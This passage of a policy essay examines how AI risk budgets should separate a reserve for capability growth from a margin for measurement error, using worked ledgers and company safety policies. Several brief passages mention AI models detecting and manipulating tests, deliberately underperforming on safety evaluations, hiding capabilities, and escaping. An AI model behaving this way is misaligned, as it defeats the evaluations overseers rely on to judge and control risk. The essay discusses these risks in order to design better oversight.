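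Even so, a company that sized its buffer in 2025 should probably check it again. If the buffer was just large enough to cover six months of capability growth between tests, it would last only three months at twice the pace. Testing every three months would solve that problem, but it would not correct a test that misses part of a model's ability. At the Byron nuclear plant, years of repeated checks missed the error because they all relied on the same faulty meter.

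### Harder measurements

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much a small measurement error can matter. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

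METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's main benchmark estimate. A company that wanted to allow for that much uncertainty would have to act well before its best estimate reached 2.

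Anthropic had reported trouble with this kind of judgment months earlier. Its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in February it found Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold that then applied. But it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and doing so took more subjective assessments than the company would have liked. It promised a sabotage risk report for each future leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than rely only on those assessments.

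The tests may also become less reliable. In its current policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model can do that, testers have more reason to doubt a low score, but they can't calculate from the warning how many points to add to a margin.

An invented increase in error shows how the two changes combine. Take the company with the 10-point margin again, and suppose its models used to improve by 1 point a month. The table shows how long it takes for a model's real ability to reach the unacceptable tier:

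| Monthly improvement | Test understates ability by 4 points | Test understates ability by 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2 points | 3 months | 2 months |

Doubling the pace cuts the time from six months to three, and the larger error cuts it further, to two. If the company ignored error, it would think it had five months at the faster pace.

Capability growth and measurement error may also share a cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and more capable models may be better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI already lists deliberate underperformance on safety tests as a research concern. If growth and error rise together, a shared margin saves less, as in the river example.

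### The case for one broad margin

Anthropic's experience is evidence that the parts of a margin are hard to measure. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer based on how far the company had scaled up its models. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic says it did not explicitly design its tests in one area to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it relied on observations and rough estimates.

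In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the precise buffer. Its new policy required it to show that models were sufficiently far from a threshold and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect them. If the company could not size one buffer with confidence, separate exact figures for growth and error might look more precise without being so. A comprehensive rewrite of the policy in February 2026 introduced the risk reports.

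A single broad margin also avoids arguments about whether a change counts as capability growth or measurement error. Suppose a user finds a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at finding security flaws. The model's useful ability has grown, but the discovery also shows that the original test missed something. If growth and error had separate allowances, staff might spend time deciding which one the change should count against, or choose the one with more room. A single margin only requires them to check whether the model is still far enough from the threshold. If progress is slower than expected, it also leaves more room for error.

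These are good reasons not to demand exact numbers, but weaker reasons for not recording what a margin is for. A company could estimate roughly how far its models will advance before the next test and require some room to remain after that advance. Google uses alert thresholds to account for progress and more demanding tests to account for understated ability, which shows that developers can treat the two needs differently without an exact figure for either.

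Simplicity would be a stronger argument if outsiders could see when the margin was running out. The public policies do not show whether any developer has let capability growth use up the part of the margin meant for measurement error, because none of them gives the size of that part. The Commission's requirement for details of safety margins could help the AI Office find out, but only if companies explain how much of the margin is for growth.

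### No shared ceiling in these texts

All of these buffers concern a single developer's models. Neither the EU code nor the three company policies set a numerical limit on the total risk from AI or divide one among developers, so there is no total from which to hold back a reserve. Under the EU code, companies are asked to judge a model's "overall systemic risk", but this covers only the risks from that one model. They may estimate risk as a percentage chance of a certain amount of damage, but the code sets no maximum.

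The risk budgets proposed by Campos and colleagues, and by Banerjee and Raju, set numerical limits, but those limits don't apply to a total shared by rival developers.

Anthropic accepts part of the reasoning behind a shared limit. It writes that what matters to society is the risk to "the ecosystem as a whole", and recommends that outside bodies decide whether each leading developer's safety argument is good enough. But those bodies would not divide a fixed total of risk among developers. Anthropic also no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

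All three companies let rivals' conduct affect their decisions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google may consider what other public models can already do. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision.

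If total risk were capped, extra risk from one developer would leave less for the others, but under these policies it can justify weaker safeguards at other developers. This is like a sewage works asking to discharge another kilogram because a factory upstream is already 10 kilograms over its limit. That kilogram, like the next applicant's, might make little difference on its own. OpenAI's conditions would restrain this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

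## Would an AI risk budget need two accounts?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing a shared ceiling on AI risk. They suggest that the US government could require every leading company to keep its existential risk, the chance that its AI permanently disempowers or destroys humanity, below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. Outside assessors with access to the companies would estimate this risk.

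Their example has three companies and assumes the most dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months if nobody slows down. If each company ran a risk of 1 per cent a month, their combined risk over that time would be about 42 per cent, and a fourth company with the same limit would raise it to about 52 per cent. A limit per company therefore lets total risk grow with the number of companies. Under a shared ceiling, room for the fourth company would have to come from the other companies' allowances or from a reserve, as would room for any upward correction to the first three companies' risk estimates.

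### An illustrative ledger

All the figures in this ledger are invented. One unit is a one-in-a-million chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe, and the ceiling is 100 units, or one in 10,000 per year. For comparison, Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats the yearly risk of death per plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

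Adding the shares is reasonable at this scale. The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is never higher than the sum of their separate chances, and almost equals it when those chances are small and independent.

| Step | Existing developers | New developers | Growth reserve | Uncertainty margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 60 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| A new developer takes 10 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
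| Existing systems prove 12 units riskier than estimated | 72 | 10 | 5 | 13 |

The new developer applied for its 10 units, and the regulator could have refused. Nobody applied for the 12 units of risk that the existing systems had carried all along and the assessors had missed.

A second newcomer now asks for 15 units. With two accounts, the regulator has only 5 to give, so it must either refuse or take 10 from other developers, about 12 per cent of the 82 they hold. A regulator with a single pool of 18 units would admit the newcomer and have 3 left to cover all the remaining errors in developers' estimates.

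Those 3 units are probably too few. The correction showed that the true risk of existing systems was 20 per cent above the estimate. If the assessors used the same method for the two newcomers and made the same mistake, the newcomers' 25 units would really be 30, and the total would be 102. With two accounts, the same mistake would bring the total to 84.

### How growth thins an untouched margin

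In the river example, much of the uncertainty was about how much pollution the water could take. An AI risk ceiling is a political choice, so nobody has to estimate it. All the uncertainty is in estimating each developer's share of the risk, and the errors are likely to be proportional to the risk being estimated. If assessors overlook half the danger in each system, they will overlook more in total as the number of systems grows.

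The largest error the budget can absorb is then a simple ratio:

True risk ÷ estimated risk = 100 ÷ units held by developers

| Units held by developers | How far true risk can exceed the estimate |
|---|---|
| 60, the opening balance | 1.67 times |
| 70, after the first newcomer | 1.43 times |
| 75, if growth uses the whole reserve | 1.33 times |
| 82, after the correction | 1.22 times |
| 97, if the pool admits the second newcomer | 1.03 times |

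The third row shows a difficulty with separate accounts. Growth has stayed within its reserve and the margin is still 25 units, but the budget can absorb an underestimate of only 33 per cent, down from 67 per cent at the start. To keep the original protection after all the planned growth, a regulator could never issue more than 60 units. The opening balance would have to be something like 45 units for existing developers, 15 for growth and 40 for error.

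New capabilities make this worse, because assessors know less about them. Suppose their estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.2 for existing systems, but only to within a factor of 2 for new ones. The existing 60 units could be 72, and the full reserve of 15 could be 30, for a total of 102. The regulator could safely release only 14 of the 15 units it had set aside for growth.

Separate accounts therefore need a second check. Before each release, the regulator should add up the high estimates for everyone, including the applicant, and confirm that the total is still under 100.

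Bank regulation offers a model for this. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety buffers that depend on a system's training compute, autonomy and reach, with confidence intervals on the factors. A coordinator would rescore a system whenever its reach changed. But the scheme measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far. If a rival released a more autonomous one, an older system's score would fall and a ledger would appear to have spare room, even though the older system was as dangerous as before.

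### Why the case for separation is stronger for AI

A developer can change a model's risk without changing the model, by changing who can use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on access. The factor is 1 for access through the developer's own public service and lower for vetted access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

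If the factors for vetted and open access were 0.5 and 2, a 10-unit model would use 5 units of the budget with vetted customers and 20 with open weights. A regulator can require a developer to submit its decision before moving from one to the other, but no comparable procedure exists for a flaw that nobody has found.

Developers also gain from a release while others bear much of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. Each laboratory considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds and hopes to win customers by finishing early.

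In the main case, a competing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 is enough, so the competitive threshold is 33 times as high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than the main case's 75, the competitive threshold is about 7 times the joint one. The model leaves out benefits to the laboratories' customers and harm to anyone other than the laboratories.

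Gan also finds that laboratories would use part of any safety improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged pace would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the laboratories would respond by raising the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50 to 61 per cent. The risk would then fall only to 66 per cent, which removes about a quarter of the safety gain. These results come from a model with assumed inputs, so they show the direction of the incentives but not the size of the effect in practice.

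A third reason is that regulators cannot wait for a catastrophe and then correct the AI risk budget. An agency that allows too much pollution in a river can measure the damage and cut the permits. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI risks have to be assessed in advance, because checking afterwards does not work when a single failure is irreversible.

A decade without a catastrophe would also give a regulator almost no evidence about whether the margin was needed. If the true risk were 100 units, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9 per cent. If the risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be 99.0 per cent, and at a hundred times it would be about 90 per cent.

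Near misses are more informative. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, cites a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face and security failures at AI companies as sufficient evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. But someone still has to estimate how many units a near miss should count for, and that estimate is uncertain too.

Finally, growth can make the existing estimates wrong. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three, and to 81 per cent with four or five. By design, an extra laboratory adds no danger if all keep the same pace, so the whole increase comes from competitors speeding up.

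A binding cap on each developer would restrain that response. The assessors would still have to revise the existing developers' figures after every admission, because a newcomer that applies for 10 units may also raise its rivals' risk by several units. This effect also weakens the statistical case for pooling, which depends on growth and error being largely independent.

### Who could release what

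The rules below are one way to run the two accounts.

| | Growth reserve | Uncertainty margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who may release it | A public regulator | A scientific panel that does not handle applications |
| Evidence | Independent estimates of the applicant's risk, and a total of high estimates that stays under the ceiling | Proof that the estimates have become more accurate, from a method other than the one under review |
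| What to publish | Applicant, units, reason, range of estimates, balance left | Old and new error ranges, data, dissenting views, balance left |
| Forbidden use | Covering risk that already exists | Making room for a pending application |

Developers should not control either account, given the incentives in Gan's model. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. A legislature could set the ceiling, independent assessors could estimate the shares, and the regulator could decide on applications.

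The regulator would need the power to refuse deployments. Developers disagree about whether it should have that power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would not let the evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

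A later draft bill from Anthropic set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator applying such a test would assess each model separately, and so would have no reason to refuse a tenth acceptable model even if the first nine had together reached the limit on total risk.

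Voluntary restraint would not be a good substitute. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent if one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, and to 6 per cent if the rule applies to every laboratory. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

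Lifland and colleagues would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for each company. That works for the growth reserve, but the average hides how much the assessors disagree, which the regulator needs to know to protect the uncertainty margin. If three assessors put a newcomer's risk at 4, 8 and 18 units, the regulator would deduct the average, 10, from the reserve. It should also check that the margin could absorb the other 8 units if the highest estimate proved right.

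Assessors also need to use the same baseline for every developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat. If two developers' models reach the same dangerous ability, neither may count as unique, and a risk budget that uses this test could leave out both.

A newly discovered risk should go into the ledger at once, without anyone's permission, because the risk already exists. Banerjee and Raju would similarly update an AI system's risk continually as evidence comes in. Without an uncertainty margin, a system that uses its full limit would exceed their budget at the first upward revision. A margin gives the regulator time to act before total risk exceeds the ceiling.

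It should use that time to restore the margin. In the ledger, existing developers would have to cut 12 units of risk by a fixed date, through better safeguards or narrower access, which would return the margin to 25. Without this requirement, each time assessors underestimated a developer's risk, that developer's share of the budget would permanently grow.

The panel could reduce the margin only on evidence of better measurement, as US nuclear regulators do when a plant installs a more accurate meter. Agreement between similar estimates should not count. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that, among 241 AI models studied, newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistake.

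The answers also varied with the price of the model, from 7.0 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 per cent for a typical expensive one. If an agency replaced a cheap model with an expensive one, its estimate could rise by a factor of almost 1.9, but the opening balance in the ledger can absorb a factor of only 1.67.

Much of the information outsiders need is not public. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, disclosure rules do not cover most information about how far companies have automated their AI research, how they manage the risks and what incidents they have had. The piece recommends that companies generally disclose this information publicly, but give some sensitive material only to the government.

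The ledger could be public, since its units and balances would be of little use to an attacker. Each entry should include a reason, unlike those in the Columbia River's ledger. Publishing the ledger would make it easier to spot the favouritism between companies that Westover fears and the pressure on assessors that Lifland and colleagues expect.

None of these rules would stop a government from raising the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues would let the US relax its risk limit if China sped up. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 120 units would create 20 units of room even though no estimate had improved and no developer had become safer. There might be good strategic reasons to do this, but the government should record it as a decision to accept more risk. Otherwise it could add the 20 units to the growth reserve and say that the margin was intact.

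### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

All of this assumes that assessors can estimate the risk to within a factor of 2 or so, and the evidence suggests that they can't. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, their median answer was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk covered in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continued.

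A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, or 21,000 units for one kind of risk, which is about 200 times the whole ledger. The comparison is rough because the experts included harms such as inequality and counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

Better data may not help much soon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year before any extra harm from AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. For biological risks, the same paper found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

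Catastrophes are even harder to estimate because they are rare and depend on context, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that rare, extreme attacks may account for much of the expected harm and that experts struggle to estimate them intuitively. Because suitable experts were scarce, the researchers consulted people for only one of their risk models and used AI to simulate expert panels for the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports similar concerns that people who understand both AI and the relevant dangers are scarce and expensive.

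On this evidence, a 25 per cent margin could be falsely reassuring. A larger margin could cover the error, but it would leave developers little room. If true risk could be ten times the estimate, developers could hold only 10 of the 100 units, and the other 90 would have to stay unused. Existing developers start with 60 units, so they would have to cut their estimated risk by at least five-sixths before anyone else could enter.

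A ledger can be useful even when its total is wrong. If every estimate is low by the same factor, the ledger still shows which developer adds the most risk and whether the total is rising. It also keeps officials from treating what they don't know about the risk as room for more of it.

That reply fails if the budget is meant to keep risk below the ceiling. With a tenfold error, true risk is 970 units if the regulator admits the second newcomer and 820 if it refuses. Separate accounts therefore prevent 150 units of risk, more than the entire budget, but true risk is still more than eight times the ceiling.

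A regulator with estimates this poor would do better to limit something it can measure. Westover thinks there is no mature science of AI risk assessment yet, and suggests restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or barring them from using models less than six months old for that research. Lifland and colleagues would also start with simpler rules, though they see a risk limit as the eventual ideal. One of their options requires companies to use 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.

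Even this rule needs an uncertainty margin. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as using another 5 per cent of computing power for capabilities would. The effective allowance is then 10 per cent, twice what the rule appears to permit, though a regulator can plan for an error of that size. They would therefore start with a small safety requirement, perhaps 5 per cent, so that little harm would result if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. They would raise it to about 25 per cent once experience showed that the rule was producing safety research.

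### When one event is both growth and error

An AI system can become more capable and harder to assess at the same time. *AI 2040* quotes a fictional scenario in which a breakthrough in continual learning lets a model pick up new abilities after its release. The breakthrough would have huge economic value, but it would also undermine existing safety assessments because they depend on studying a model before release, so officials could reasonably classify it as growth, error or both.

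Regulators can ask whether anyone can still prevent the extra risk, without having to settle what caused it. Suppose continual learning could add 12 units to a developer's risk. Five come from a version that customers already use, and the other 7 would arise only if the developer switched the feature on for everyone. The regulator charges the 5 units to the uncertainty margin, because that risk is already present, and orders the developer to bring its risk back down. The developer has to apply to the growth reserve for the other 7, like anyone else.

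The same test works for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, a case for which Lifland and colleagues want companies to have contingency plans. The risk that someone steals the model, or that it escapes, belongs to the margin because it exists as soon as the developer has the model. The added risk from a public release does not, since the developer can still choose whether to release it.

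Developers could exploit this rule by acting first. A company could switch the feature on without applying or waiting in a queue, then report all 12 units as a discovery and have them charged to the margin. A regulator could remove most of the benefit by ordering the company to reverse the change, if that's possible. But if the company had published the model's weights, nobody could recall them, and the margin would be permanently smaller. A developer should therefore have to apply before taking any step it can't undo, and the regulator should charge such steps at the high estimate.

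A jump of this kind could also make the assessors' figures for every other company out of date, because if one company's models can learn after release, rivals may soon copy the method. Sorting the first company's jump into the right accounts would not correct those figures. The regulator would have to stop releasing the growth reserve until the assessors had reassessed every company.

### When the newcomer is safer

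In the ledger, the regulator refuses the second newcomer because the first left only 5 units in the growth reserve. Existing developers keep their places even though they turned out to be riskier than the assessors thought. If the second newcomer's technology is much safer than theirs, the rule protects the wrong companies.

But the two-account rule bars only a net addition, so a safer newcomer may be able to replace an existing developer. Suppose an existing developer holds 30 units and the newcomer could serve the same customers with 15. The replacement would reduce the total held by developers from 82 to 67. The regulator could use 12 of the 15 freed units to restore the margin to 25 and add the other 3 to the growth reserve, raising it to 8. As with Dutch nitrogen, the old system would have to shut down before the new one opened.

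Existing developers have little reason to cooperate. A company could keep units it barely needs just to shut out a rival, and the customers of the riskier system might not want to switch. The regulator could make shares expire every year, require developers to reapply, and give a fixed fraction to whoever offered the same service at the lowest risk. That would help newcomers, but companies would have far more at stake in the regulator's decisions and would put more pressure on it.

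It is also hard to know whether the newcomer is safer, because its risk estimate is the least tested in the ledger. If its true risk could be twice the estimate, the newcomer might be as risky as the developer it replaced.

The company could take the 5 units left in the reserve and start with a small group of vetted customers while assessors study the system. That would catch ordinary faults and might reveal near misses, but a trial with few users is weak evidence of what would happen with millions. The company would also have to stay in business with a third of the units it asked for.
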